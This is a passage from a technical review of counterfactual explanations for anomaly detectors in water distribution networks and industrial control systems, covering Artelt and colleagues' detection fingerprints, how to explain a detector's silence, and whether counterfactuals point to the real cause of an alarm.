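Artelt and colleagues tested the joint explanation on the same 434 sensor faults on which the separate ones had failed. The network was Area A of L-Town, a simulation based on part of Limassol in Cyprus, with 29 pressure sensors. There were five types of fault, each in three magnitudes: a constant offset, an offset proportional to the pressure, added noise, slow drift, and a power failure that made the sensor read zero. Each scenario lasted three months, and the virtual sensors were trained on the first month, which had no faults. The researchers suspected the sensor with the largest change in the explanation.

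The joint explanation identified the faulty sensor in 97% of cases, compared with 0% for the separate explanations, which nearly always pointed to the same healthy sensor. Adding the other detectors' conditions prevents this error because changing a healthy sensor's reading disrupts every prediction that relies on it.

The gap reflects the weakness of the separate explanations more than the strength of the joint one. The separate explanations scored 0.00, while picking a sensor at random would be right about once in 29 tries. *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) looked for faulty sensors in the same part of L-Town without using counterfactuals. Simply choosing the sensor whose average reading shifted most after the fault began found 87% of them. Training tree-based models to tell earlier readings from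 later ones, then choosing the sensor the models relied on most, found between 96% and 99%.

Their scenarios were different, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Their methods also require the fault's start time and data from before and after it, whereas a joint explanation needs only the last few readings. Still, 0.97 looks like one of several good results rather than a breakthrough.

An even simpler rule is to suspect the sensor with the largest residual. In the three-sensor example this picks A, whose residual is 6 m against 3 m for the others. A sensor's error enters its own residual in full but is multiplied by a weight in the other residuals, so the rule should work whenever those weights are below 1. The 2022 test did not include this rule. Until someone makes that comparison, the best argument for the joint explanation is that it gives the operator a set of readings that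 would have set off no detector, which a ranking of residuals does not.

### From an alarm to a diagnosis

Finding the sensor with the largest change is enough if the operator already knows that a sensor has failed, but usually a leak is possible too. In the causal model used by Vaquet and colleagues, a leak acts like extra demand at one point in the network. It lowers the pressure there, which affects the pressure at neighbouring points and then further away. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the network settles, the effect shrinks exponentially with distance. A sensor fault changes one measurement but not the water pressure itself, so it should show up at only one sensor, while a leak should show up at several.

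In 2025, Artelt and colleagues built a diagnostic method on this difference. It works as follows:

1. Train the virtual sensors on a period without events, and keep the recorded readings.
2. Simulate many leaks and sensor faults on a digital model of the network.
3. For every alarm in the simulations, compute the change to the readings that would have kept the detectors silent. This is the detection fingerprint.
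4. Train a classifier to tell leaks from sensor faults by their fingerprints.
5. When a real alarm sounds, compute its fingerprint, classify it, and show the operator both results.

The 2025 method chooses the altered readings from recorded normal ones to keep them plausible. It finds the suitable record nearest to the actual readings, measured by the sum of absolute changes, and subtracts the actual readings from it.

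Suppose the archive holds the two records from the earlier example, (50, 50, 50) from a quiet night and (45, 46, 46) from a busy evening. The alarm at (44, 50, 50) is 6 m from the night record and 9 m from the evening one, so the fingerprint is (+6, 0, 0). Euclidean distance would have favoured the evening record and given (+1, −4, −4), which spreads the change across all three sensors. Real fingerprints are never as clean as (+6, 0, 0) because no recorded moment exactly matches the present at every healthy sensor, so one has to look for large changes and ignore small ones.

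The printed formula also requires the record to stop every detector from raising an alarm while the present observations stay fixed, as in 2022. This condition is hard to satisfy. In the example, A would have to be at least 50 m while B and C average at most 46 m, but a record with such a gap would have caused an alarm itself, so it can't be in the archive. The condition is even harder to meet during a power failure, because a normal record would have to predict a pressure near zero. The tests include power failures, so the program presumably relaxed this condition or let the observation change as well. If the observation may change, every record without an alarm qualifies, and the program would choose the nearest one.

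If a leak near A lowers the readings to 44, 48 and 49 m, the fingerprint relative to the quiet night is (+6, +2, +1), which looks like a leak because all three pressures are too low. But the busy evening is nearer, 6 m away rather than 9 m, and it gives (+1, −2, −3). High demand and a leak both lower the pressure across the network, so an archive that mixes day and night can hide the pattern the classifier needs. It would help to limit the search to hours with similar demand and to include the flow into the network, which rises with a leak.

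The isolation fingerprint explains why the classifier chose a sensor fault rather than a leak. The method finds the nearest stored detection fingerprint that the classifier assigns to the other type, and subtracts the alarm's fingerprint from it. If the alarm has the fingerprint (+6, 0, 0) and the nearest leak has (+6, +2, +1), the isolation fingerprint is (0, +2, +1). This means the classifier would have called the alarm a leak if B had also been 2 m too low and C 1 m too low.

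That sentence is useful because it suggests a check. If a portable gauge near B shows a lower pressure than B's sensor does, the diagnosis may be wrong. The numbers are harder to read because they are changes to a set of changes, so a control room would need to translate them into pressures. The published tests measure how well the method detects and classifies events but don't evaluate the isolation fingerprints.

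### What the detection tables measure

Artelt and colleagues tested the method on two simulated networks. The smaller one, Hanoi, has four pressure sensors and a flow meter at the inlet, and each node stands for a whole district. Because a utility's model of its network is never exact, they trained the classifier on a model whose pipe parameters differed from those of the "real" network by up to 5% and whose demands differed by up to 10%. There were 204 scenarios with a leak and 52 with a faulty sensor.

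The other network was Area A of L-Town. The training data came from a version with artificial demand and included 534 leaks and 377 sensor faults. The test data came from another version with noisy, realistic demand and some valves closed, and included 377 sensor faults but only 35 leaks.

The detection results are easy to misread because the rates aren't calculated in the usual way. Normally, the true positive and false negative rates add up to 1, because together they cover all the time during which an event was under way. In these tables, and in the one from 2022, the true and false positive rates add up to 1, and so do the true and false negative rates. The papers don't say what they divided by, but these sums mean that the positive rates are shares of the alarms and the negative rates are shares of the silent time steps.

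The values support this reading. In Hanoi, the false-negative column falls from 0.22 for small leaks to 0 for large ones, which fits the share of silent time steps that occurred during a leak. If the labels were swapped and the column held the false-alarm rate, that rate would depend on the size of a leak that hadn't started yet.

| Scenarios | Alarms raised during the event | Silent time steps that fell during the event |
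|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, leaks | 98% | 8% |
| Hanoi, sensor faults | 98% | 10% |
| L-Town, leaks | 84% | 28% |
| L-Town, small leaks | 58% | 35% |
| L-Town, sensor faults | 100% | 1% |

In the scenarios with small leaks, 42% of the alarms were false. The other 58% were correct, but the tables don't give the share of small leaks that the detector found. The classifier can only label an alarm as a leak or a sensor fault, so every false alarm gets a wrong diagnosis, along with a fingerprint that makes it look well founded.

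### Do fingerprints beat plain residuals?

For comparison, Artelt and colleagues trained the same types of classifier directly on the absolute residuals. One type was a decision tree. The other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training cases. Recall is the share of cases of a given type that the classifier labels correctly:

| Recall for | Tree, fingerprints | Tree, residuals | Nearest neighbour, fingerprints | Nearest neighbour, residuals |
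|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, leaks | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Hanoi, sensor faults | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| L-Town, small leaks | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| L-Town, medium leaks | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| L-Town, large leaks | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| L-Town, sensor faults | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Hanoi, the fingerprints were clearly better with both classifiers. The tree trained on residuals recognised 99% of leaks, but only because it classified almost everything as a leak, so it missed five out of six sensor faults.

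For small leaks in L-Town, the decision tree's recall was 0.91 with fingerprints and 0.32 with residuals. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, the gap shrank to 0.99 against 0.90, and for the other events it practically vanished. The residuals must therefore have contained most of the information, but the tree failed to extract it.

The three-sensor example suggests why. A fault at A gives residuals of 6, 3 and 3 m, which look like an event that affects the whole network, whereas its fingerprint of (+6, 0, 0) shows a change only at A. A leak lowers the readings and the predictions together, so the residuals can stay small while the fingerprint shows every drop. A tree that tests one sensor at a time needs many tests to undo this mixing in the residuals, and the fingerprint has already undone it.

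Part of the fingerprints' advantage could also come from keeping the signs, which lets the classifier learn that leaks make pressures too low. The comparison used absolute residuals, which discard the signs. Comparing against signed residuals would have been fairer.

Artelt and colleagues still recommend the decision tree, because the nearest-neighbour classifier takes more computation and, they suspect, memorises examples without learning a general rule. The extra computation is a sound reason, but the suspicion about memorising is less convincing, because the classifier did very well on a network with different demand and closed valves, where memorised examples should have helped less.

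The L-Town leak results are based on 35 scenarios. If the three leak sizes were equally common, the 0.91 for small leaks comes from about a dozen scenarios. Each scenario can produce thousands of alarms, but alarms from the same leak resemble each other, so they add little independent evidence.

Counting out-of-range sensors may also separate leaks from faults, without fingerprints or a trained classifier. Melnikov, Dorofieiev and colleagues (2025), in *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies*, simulated leaks in Area A of L-Town and counted how many pressure sensors left their normal range. Leaks of 1.6 m³ per hour or more almost always affected several sensors. If their detector raises an alarm and only one sensor is out of range, they conclude that the sensor is probably faulty. At 1.2 m³ per hour, the most common count was zero,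 so the rule often can't be applied to small leaks. Fingerprints did best relative to residuals on these small leaks, and a direct comparison with the counting rule would show whether they justify their added complexity.

### Unknown events and simultaneous faults

Artelt and colleagues state that the method can only handle event types in its training data. It will classify a stuck valve or a sudden rise in demand as a leak or a sensor fault. They suggest letting the classifier reject a case and explain why.

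*Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this but doesn't use counterfactuals. The system simulates leaks, unusual demand, sensor faults and valve errors in a hydraulic model to check whether each could have produced the readings. It recommends digging only if the evidence supports a leak in one zone and excludes the other causes. Otherwise it requests more measurements or abstains.

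In a test with 250 events that were not leaks, the system would have sent a crew to one of them. Without the check for other causes, it would have sent crews to 50. The tradeoff is that the system often takes no action. In another test with 550 mixed events, it acted on 223 and was right about 214 of them. It also depends on a hydraulic model of the network, whereas the fingerprints need one only to produce training examples.

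Mu and colleagues also raise a doubt about training on simulated leaks. They took 194 real repairs from a Chinese utility's records and calculated the pressure drop each leak would have caused. At the best possible location, the median drop was 2.3 mm, while they put the sensor noise at 15 cm. The median leak lost about 0.4 m³ per hour. In L-Town, Melnikov and colleagues usually found no sensor out of range at three times that rate. The networks differ, and Artelt and colleagues don't give flow rates for what they call small leaks. But if most of a utility's leaks are this small, they hardly show up in pressure readings, and no method of explaining or classifying alarms can make up for that.

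Both papers by Artelt and colleagues assume one fault at a time. In the example, if A and B both fail and read 44 m while C correctly reads 50 m, the smallest joint change that silences all three detectors is to lower C by 4 m. The explanation then points to the only working sensor as the faulty one. Leaks can also overlap. In the standard L-Town data, according to Melnikov and colleagues, 14 leaks began in the first year and only 10 were repaired before it ended, so several were often active together.

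The method also explains each time step separately, so with readings every five minutes, an operator could get twelve fingerprints an hour for a single leak. Artelt and colleagues suggest combining them so that there is less to read. This might also improve the diagnosis. Faults that added noise were the hardest sensor faults to recognise, with a recall of 0.78 in L-Town and 0.59 in Hanoi for the decision tree. A noisy sensor's reading is sometimes close to correct by chance, and a single time step can't show that the readings fluctuate.

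The method does not enforce the laws of hydraulics. Choosing from recorded readings keeps the altered pressures realistic, but the virtual sensors are plain regressions and could still predict a negative pressure, for instance when a broken sensor sends a value far outside their training range. Artelt and colleagues propose building physical laws into the models. They also call a user study an essential next step, since no operator has yet used the fingerprints to decide whether to send a digging crew or a technician.

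## How can a detector's silence be explained?

Suppose sensor A reads 48.5 m one night while B and C read 50 m. An operator used to seeing 50 m at A may ask why there is no alarm. The fingerprints in the previous section can't answer this, because Artelt and colleagues define them only for time steps when the detector raised an alarm. Sulem and colleagues likewise define a counterfactual as a change from alarm to no alarm.

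Reversing the search is simple in principle, but the foil is harder to specify. When an alarm sounds, the foil is "no alarm", a single familiar state. When the detector stays silent, the foil could be an alarm for a leak, a dead sensor or a failed pump, and each of these would have changed the readings differently, so the operator has to name the event they expected.

Database researchers face the same problem when a query doesn't return an expected row. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)* (2020) observes that missing rows typically far outnumber returned ones. In *To not miss the forest for the trees* (2021), a why-not question must therefore describe the missing row. The description can leave details open. For example, it can specify a person named Sue who had an address in 2019 without naming the city. Similarly, an operator could ask why there was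 no alarm for a leak near A without giving the leak's size.

The operator has to supply the foil, the outcome they expected instead, because the model often doesn't contain it. *Questioning the AI* (2020), which draws on interviews with practitioners, describes a shared struggle with tools that could explain "why" but not "why not". It suggests letting users state the outcome they expected.

### The smallest change that would have raised the alarm

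The simplest answer comes from turning the earlier search around:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x')\ge\tau+\varepsilon$$

The small margin ε is needed because the score has to exceed the threshold τ, not just reach it. In the example, the residuals are 1.5 m at A and 0.75 m at B and C, and the threshold is 2 m. The alarm would have sounded if A had read just over 0.5 m lower, and no smaller change would have been enough.

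With linear virtual sensors, the reversed problem is no longer convex, because a single residual outside the threshold is enough for an alarm, whereas silence requires every residual to be within it. The solver therefore has to solve a separate small problem for each residual and direction, six in total here, and keep the solution with the lowest objective value.

That answer may add little to what the operator can already see. If all the sensors share one threshold and no weight is larger than 1, the smallest change is always to move the reading with the largest residual the rest of the way to the threshold. A display reading "A: 1.5 m of 2 m" would give the operator the same information.

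The reversed search is more useful for detectors that don't produce a residual for each sensor. *A Comprehensive Scalable Framework for Cloud-Native Pattern Detection with Enhanced Expressiveness* (2024) applies it to software that searches logs for patterns of events. When a pattern has no match, the software first checks that the required event types, pairs of types and time constraints occur in the data. It then looks for small shifts in the recorded times that would have produced a match, and adds them up to measure the total change.

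Suppose a rule should raise an alarm when a valve closes and a pump then starts, but the log records the pump starting 0.3 seconds before the valve closes. If messages can arrive up to a second late, the explanation is that the alarm would have sounded if the valve's entry had been a little over 0.3 seconds earlier. An engineer would suspect the clocks or the network rather than the rule.

### How much could have changed without an alarm?

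A semi-factual gives the operator the opposite kind of information, namely how far the readings could have moved with the detector still silent. For A at 48.5 m and the others at 50 m, the limits are:

| Reading changed | Furthest fall without an alarm | Furthest rise without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| B alone | 2.5 m | 1 m |
| C alone | 2.5 m | 1 m |
| all three by the same amount | no limit | no limit |

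B could have read up to 2.5 m lower without causing an alarm. Beyond that, C's detector would have raised one, because its prediction depends on B. Each limit applies only if the other readings stay the same. If B had read 2.5 m lower and A 0.5 m lower, C's residual would have been 2.25 m and the alarm would have sounded.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney report that semi-factuals have no universally accepted definition. One difficulty is that a good semi-factual should make a large change but alter few inputs, and these two aims conflict. The definitions in the literature give very different results for the example:

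| Definition | Result for readings of 48.5, 50 and 50 m |
|---|---|
| the largest change that leaves the decision the same | none exists, because all three readings can move together without limit |
| a change to few inputs that brings them no further from the decision boundary | for instance, B lower by 1.5 to 2.5 m |
| the smallest set of readings that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are | all three readings |
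| the smallest set of readings that gives the same decision when the others have a default value of 50 m | the empty set |

*Even-if Explanations* (2024) uses the largest change that leaves the outcome the same, and lets users state which inputs they would most like changed. Its examples concern job applicants, such as one who would be hired even if they had asked for remote work. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney point out that this definition assumes yes/no or categorical inputs, so it doesn't suit pressures unless an engineer sets limits on them.

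The last two rows are two versions of what Artelt, Olsen and Tierney call a minimum sufficient reason. They describe the stricter version in their text, but their formula only sets the other inputs to a default value. To explain silence, the stricter version requires every reading, while the default-value version requires none.

The stricter version also shows why silence is harder to explain than an alarm. In the original example, A at 44 m and B at 50 m are enough to explain the alarm, because no value of C could bring both A's and B's residuals within the threshold. No two readings can explain silence, because the third sensor could always have read something that set off an alarm.

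A semi-factual can also come from the archive. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, describe methods that find a recorded case with the same outcome but more extreme values, such as a patient with a higher temperature whom doctors also sent home. One family of methods finds the nearest case with the opposite outcome, then picks the same-outcome case most similar to that one. In a control room, this could produce "on 3 March, A read 48.1 m and there was no alarm either". But if the detector missed a leak that day, the explanation would use one missed event to justify another.

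Even an accurate semi-factual may reassure people too much. Aryal and Keane review an experiment by McCloy and Byrne in which Philip has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. People who read that he would have reacted to the banana split too judged his choice to be less of a cause. Aryal and Keane conclude that semi-factuals discourage people from questioning an outcome. An operator who learns that B could have read 2.5 m lower may conclude that the network is healthy, when it could equally mean that the detector is insensitive to B.

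### What was absent

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by what the patient doesn't have. Someone with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no chills or sputum, probably has flu and not pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, call the chills and sputum pertinent negatives, meaning things that had to be absent for the classification to stand. To find them, they solve

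$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,g(x+\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where δ may only add to the input. The function g measures how far the original class still leads the best alternative, the two middle terms keep the addition small and sparse, and the last term uses an autoencoder, AE, to keep the result realistic. The weights c, β and γ balance these aims. A pertinent negative is therefore a counterfactual that may add things but not remove them. The corresponding pertinent positive is the smallest part of the input that is enough on its own for the same decision.

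This works well for logs, where an entry is either present or absent, as in "There was no alarm because the log contained no disk errors." What absence means for part of a pressure reading is less clear. The 2018 method mostly treats zero as absence, so "adding" to a pressure means raising it. In the example, the smallest change that would trigger an alarm would then be to raise B and C by just over 0.5 m each, and the explanation would be that there was no alarm because two healthy sensors didn't read higher.

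*Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) replaces zero with a base value for each input. Ideally the user supplies this value, but the default is the median. A pertinent negative must then leave every input at least as far from its base value as it was before. With a base of 50 m, the pertinent negative lowers A by just over 0.5 m, which is also the smallest change. The base value therefore determines whether the explanation names the low sensor or the two healthy ones.

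The 2019 method also redefines a pertinent positive as an input that is closer to the base values but gets the same decision, which makes it a kind of semi-factual. The pertinent positive for silence is empty, because the detector is also silent when every sensor reads the base value of 50 m. This seems right, since nothing in particular has to be present for a detector to stay silent.

### A pressure loss with no residual

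This detector stays silent as long as the sensors agree, as the earlier example with no pressure anywhere showed. Suppose a failure at the source lowers all three readings from 50 m to 40 m, which leaves every residual at zero. The smallest change that would have raised an alarm is just over 2 m at any one sensor, the same as before the failure. An operator can't tell from this explanation whether the network is healthy or has lost a fifth of its pressure.

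The blind spot appears only if the foil is a network-wide loss of pressure. If the search can only lower all three readings by the same amount, it finds no solution, which means that no fall of this kind, however large, would have raised an alarm. The operator needs to know this, but the weighted form of the search would hide it because it always returns some input.

Virtual sensors fitted to real data may not be completely blind to such a fall. If all readings fall by c metres, each residual changes by

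$$c\,\Bigl(1-\sum_k w_k\Bigr)$$

where the w_k are the weights on the other sensors. With weights that add up to 0.9, a 10 m fall produces a residual of only 1 m, and the alarm sounds only after a fall of more than 20 m. Daily demand moves all the pressures in a network up and down together, so a regression on normal data is likely to learn weights of this sort.

Control engineers check for such gaps when they design a detector. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes a measure of the residuals' lowest sensitivity to any fault. If this measure is zero, at least one fault component can't be detected. Sensors can also drift together. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a report on checking calibration while a plant is running that includes techniques to account for such common-mode problems. In the water example, a separate alarm for low absolute pressure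 would close the gap.

### Simulated events as foils

Operators think in terms of leaks and failed pumps, so it would be natural to use a simulated event as the foil. The question would then be how large a leak at a given place must be before the alarm sounds:

$$q^*_n(t)=\min\{\,q:\ f(y_n(q,t+k))=\text{alarm for some } k\le K\,\}$$

Here f is the detector, y_n(q, t + k) denotes the simulated readings k time steps after a leak of size q begins at place n, and K is the time allowed for detection. A hydraulic model changes all the readings together, so the resulting counterfactual is also more plausible than one that changes a single sensor's reading.

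In an invented example, the pressure starts at 50 m everywhere, and each litre per second lost near A lowers it by 1 m at A, 0.4 m at B and 0.2 m at C. A's residual then grows by 0.7 m for each litre per second, so the alarm sounds at just under 2.9 litres per second, when A's pressure has fallen by almost 2.9 m. If only A's reading changed, a fall of 2 m would be enough. The single-sensor explanation makes the detector look more sensitive to leaks than it is, because a real leak also lowers the predictions.

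Engineers already do similar calculations to test detectors. Oil & Gas Journal's *Method gives realistic analysis of leak-detection systems* (2005) describes software that adds artificial leaks to recorded data from an oil pipeline, then runs the detector on it. The detector had a 95% chance of finding a leak within 24 hours if the leak was at least about 0.65% of the pipeline's design throughput, and it raised less than one false alarm per month for each pipeline segment. After 24 hours, detection became increasingly unlikely because the detector's internal model had adapted to the leak, so a second day without an alarm was little further evidence that there was no leak.

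Regulators also state detection limits as event sizes. According to the EPA (2014), the US environmental regulator, tightness tests on underground tanks and their pipelines must detect a leak of 0.10 gallons per hour with at least 95% probability. *Invariant Subspaces of Riesz Spectral Systems with Application to Fault Detection* (2016) simulates two faults and reports a minimum detectable severity of 0.05 for one and 0.15 for the other. Its simulations also show that milder faults take longer to detect. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) explains that noise limits how far engineers can lower such minimums, because a fault has to stand out from the largest residual that noise alone could cause.

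*Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks* (Stahlhofen, Artelt and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated leaks to study how a residual detector's sensitivity varies with location. All these studies describe what a detector can find in general. No published method seems to calculate what a detector could have found on a particular night without alarms and give the operator the result as an explanation.

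Such a method would be worth building because operators could easily act on its answer. If the alarm should sound at 2.9 litres per second and someone reports a leak near A of about five, the silence is evidence against the report. It would be almost no evidence about a suspected leak of one litre per second. Finding the threshold size would require a simulation with that night's demand and noise.

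### When a rule holds the alarm back

Sometimes the readings were abnormal enough for an alarm and something else prevented it. The clearest treatment comes from smart homes and offices, where software follows rules such as "if the room is empty, turn off the lamp". Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, define a counterfactual explanation for these systems as the smallest change that would have produced one specific foil. They treat "an expected event did not occur" as a separate case, with three possible reasons:

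| Why nothing happened | What would have had to be different |
|---|---|
| no rule for the expected action had its conditions met | the conditions of such a rule |
| a suitable rule was ready, but a conflicting rule had higher priority | the conditions of the conflicting rule |
| no suitable rule was ready, and a conflicting rule was | both |

An alarm system can stay silent because one rule blocks another. Suppose one rule raises an alarm when the pressure falls below 45 m, and a higher-priority rule blocks alarms during maintenance. If the pressure is 44 m and someone left the maintenance switch on, the right explanation is "there would have been an alarm if the maintenance switch had been off". A search that varies only the pressure can't find this explanation.

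Trapp and colleagues discard changes the user can't make, such as sunnier weather, whenever a workable change exists. They rank the rest by the number of changes, how recently the relevant states occurred, how many other devices would be affected, and how unusual the states are. The filter suits someone who wants to turn a lamp off, but a control-room system would have to omit it. An operator who asks why no alarm sounded doesn't want to cause one, and the most informative change may be one the filter would discard, such as a burst pipe.

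In one scene from a user study, a speaker stayed off. The ordinary causal explanation was that no rule had run, which the listener could have guessed. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would have been on if a meeting had not been in progress.

### The evidence from missed events

There is very little direct evidence on how to explain a detector's silence. Artelt and colleagues tested explanations of alarms on hundreds of simulated faults, but there seems to be no comparable test of explanations for missing alarms in sensor data. The closest example is CoMTE's explanation of the one network fault that an autoencoder missed.

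There is more work on image detectors that overlook objects. The method in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) can highlight the parts of a picture that support detecting an object, even if the detector missed it. In one picture, the detector missed a backpack although it treated the straps as evidence for one. In an example from *DExT* (2022), a detector gave a motorcycle a confidence of 0.13, below the 0.5 required to report it.

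*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traces each missed object to the step that failed. The detector may never have proposed the right region, may have shifted the region off the object, or may have classified the object as background or as something else. It may also have detected the object correctly, then discarded that result in favour of a badly placed duplicate. The study found that misses that looked like location errors mostly came from the classifier, so guessing the cause from the detector's output can lead an engineer to examine the wrong component.

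All three methods need someone to point out the missed object first. Someone can do that in a test with labelled pictures, but an operator who asks about a night without alerts usually doesn't know whether there was anything to find. *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (2019) also starts from known attacks that raised no alert. Its analysts then look for flaws in the detection engine, in how developers built the system, and in how updates reached it. They can therefore find a cause such as a missing update, which a counterfactual on the input data could not reveal.

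A detector's silence may sometimes be correct. *Know Unreported Roadway Incidents in Real-time* (2024) examines traffic incidents that people reported but a detector did not flag. Speeds had hardly changed from their usual pattern, and most cases fell outside peak hours. The reports may have been false, or the incidents too minor to slow the traffic.

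## Does the explanation identify the real cause of the alarm?

A counterfactual changes the readings that reach the detector, not the plant itself. A change that silences the alarm therefore need not repair anything.

Take the leak from the previous section, where every litre per second lost near A lowers the pressure by 1 m at A, 0.4 m at B and 0.2 m at C. A leak of 6 litres per second brings the readings down from 50 m to 44, 47.6 and 48.8 m, and the alarm sounds. The closest counterfactual raises A's reading by 2.2 m. An operator could try to act on that in several ways:

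| Action | Alarm afterwards | Leak afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| add 2.2 m to A's reading in the software | silent | 6 litres per second |
| raise the pressure everywhere by 2.2 m | still sounding | slightly more than 6 |
| repair a little over half of the leak | silent | about 2.8 litres per second |
| repair the whole leak | silent | none |

Only the last action solves the problem, and the counterfactual doesn't include it. An operator who treated the explanation as an instruction might well turn up the pumps, because that is how control rooms raise pressure. All three readings would rise together, the residuals would barely change, and more water would escape.

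If a sensor is faulty, the same mistake can do harm and look like a success. In the original example, the broken sensor at A reads 44 m while the real pressure is 50 m, and the closest counterfactual changes the reading to 48 m. If a crew opened a valve and raised the real pressure near A by 4 m, the sensor would read 48 m and the alarm would stop, but the faulty reading would have led the crew to raise the real pressure to 54 m. If the sensor were stuck at 44 m, changing the pressure at A would not affect its reading.

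### Counterfactuals as instructions

Some papers nevertheless offer counterfactuals as advice. In *ASTRO*, Yar, Lail and Shah (2026) describe a detector for industrial control systems that combines a graph of the sensors with a neural network for time series. Under the heading "Actionable Recourse", they plot an attack sequence next to the smallest change that would have made the detector return "normal". They write that showing operators this change, such as lowering a pressure or closing a hacked actuator, provides "a real time mitigation strategy".

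Yar and colleagues measured detection and speed. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.990 on SWaT, the water treatment test plant, and took 12.4 ms to score a window of readings, not including the search for a counterfactual. They did not test any of the suggested changes in a plant or a simulator.

Closing a valve that an attacker has opened would be sensible, but the operator first has to know that the attacker opened it. Many of the attacks in SWaT instead overwrite a sensor's reading. If an attacker makes a sensor show a high pressure, an operator who follows the explanation's advice to "lower the pressure" will adjust a process that may have been running normally.

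On a log of 138 hours of normal operation, the detector falsely flagged about 20,000 seconds, or roughly 145 seconds per hour. The search could find a counterfactual for each of them, which would suggest changing a plant that had nothing wrong with it.

Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Anomaly Detection*, propose using counterfactuals in maintenance to locate a malfunction or to find a stopgap when the repair has to wait. They imagine a generator with a broken cooling system and no replacement heat pump, where running at a lower load might keep a circuit board cool enough. The idea is reasonable, but the counterfactual only shows that the board should be cooler, so choosing a lower load relies on knowing that load produces heat.

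Their experiment was simpler. They trained a neural network to detect anomalies in recordings of horizontal and vertical acceleration from bearings on a test rig, then used CoMTE to explain one alarm. In the counterfactual, the horizontal acceleration stays within about ±2. They conclude that a maintainer would know from this to put less stress on the bearing.

But a worn bearing shakes because it is worn. A lower load might reduce the measured vibration, and so would moving the accelerometer further away, but neither would repair the bearing. The finding that weaker vibration would have been normal is also close to circular. The data don't record when each fault began, so Cummins and colleagues labelled a window anomalous if its vibration was more than three standard deviations above the mean. A detector trained on these labels learns to classify strong vibration as anomalous and weaker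 vibration as normal. They present the work as a proof of concept and did not change the load on any bearing.

To justify acting on this kind of advice, someone would have to test the suggested change. For bearings, that could mean running a few dozen until the alarm sounds, lowering the load on half of them, and comparing how long the two halves last. The test has to measure actual damage, such as hours until failure or water lost. It can't use the anomaly score, because the search chose the change to lower that score. The advice would also have to name something an operator can set, such as a load or a pump speed. The test would have to include false alarms, for which the best action is usually to do nothing.

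### Attacks with a known target

It is easier to test whether an explanation at least points to the right component, because researchers can manipulate a component themselves. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested feature attributions this way in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. They used 47 attacks from SWaT and WADI, the water distribution test network. In these attacks, staff had overwritten the values of sensors or actuators (devices such as pumps and valves that carry out commands). Some attacks changed several signals, so the 47 attacks included 67 manipulations. A simulated chemical plant provided another 89 manipulations.

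The simplest attribution ranks the signals by the detector's prediction error. Earlier work had made this look reliable, with one study finding the right signal near the top for eight out of ten SWaT attacks. But SWaT contains 32 attacks, and over the full collection the results were much worse:

| Detector | Manipulated signal ranked first | Ranked in the top ten | Average position (0 = top, 1 = bottom) |
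|---|---|---|---|
| autoregressive model | 8% | 35% | 0.38 |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 0.30 |
| convolutional network | 39% | 68% | 0.19 |
| GRU network | 30% | 72% | 0.14 |
| LSTM network | 24% | 66% | 0.17 |

A random ranking would give an average position of about 0.5. The first two detectors model each signal separately, so they can't detect when a signal is only responding to another one. Fung and colleagues think this is why those two did worst. The three neural networks predict each signal from all the signals. Each row covers only the manipulations that its detector caught, between 86 and 130 of the 156, so the detectors weren't judged on the same cases.

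At the moment of the alarm, more elaborate attribution methods did worse than the plain errors for every network. Fung and colleagues tried SHAP, LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security software), and saliency maps, which measure how strongly the error responds to a slight change in each input. The three methods' average positions were between 0.19 and 0.26.

In a preliminary test, Fung and colleagues took normal data and altered a single input so that it was the only source of error. Saliency maps and LEMNA beat the plain errors every time, so both methods were good at explaining the detector. In a plant, however, a manipulated signal makes other signals respond, so an accurate account of what raised the detector's error may be a poor guide to what the attacker did. This seems to be the clearest experimental evidence that explaining the detector and finding the cause are separate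 tasks.

### Why the moment of the alarm is a bad time to explain it

In one SWaT attack, a chemical sensor called AIT504 falsely reported a value of 16, and the plant began to shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. One of the networks raised the alarm more than 100 seconds later. By then, many signals had moved away from their expected values in response, and the original manipulation no longer stood out.

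Early alarms have a different problem because the networks take in the last 50 time steps, and a window that ends soon after the attack begins contains mostly normal data. When Fung and colleagues used a window that started exactly when the attack began, LEMNA's average position improved from 0.25 to 0.11 with the convolutional network and from 0.24 to 0.08 with the GRU network. LEMNA did about as well on attacks the detector had missed.

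An operator doesn't know when an attack began, so this isn't an option while the alarm is sounding. Fung and colleagues suggest trying different starting times on stored data afterwards. For immediate use, they got the best results by averaging three attributions (plain errors, saliency maps and LEMNA) between 25 and 50 seconds after the alarm, with extra weight on saliency maps and LEMNA for actuators.

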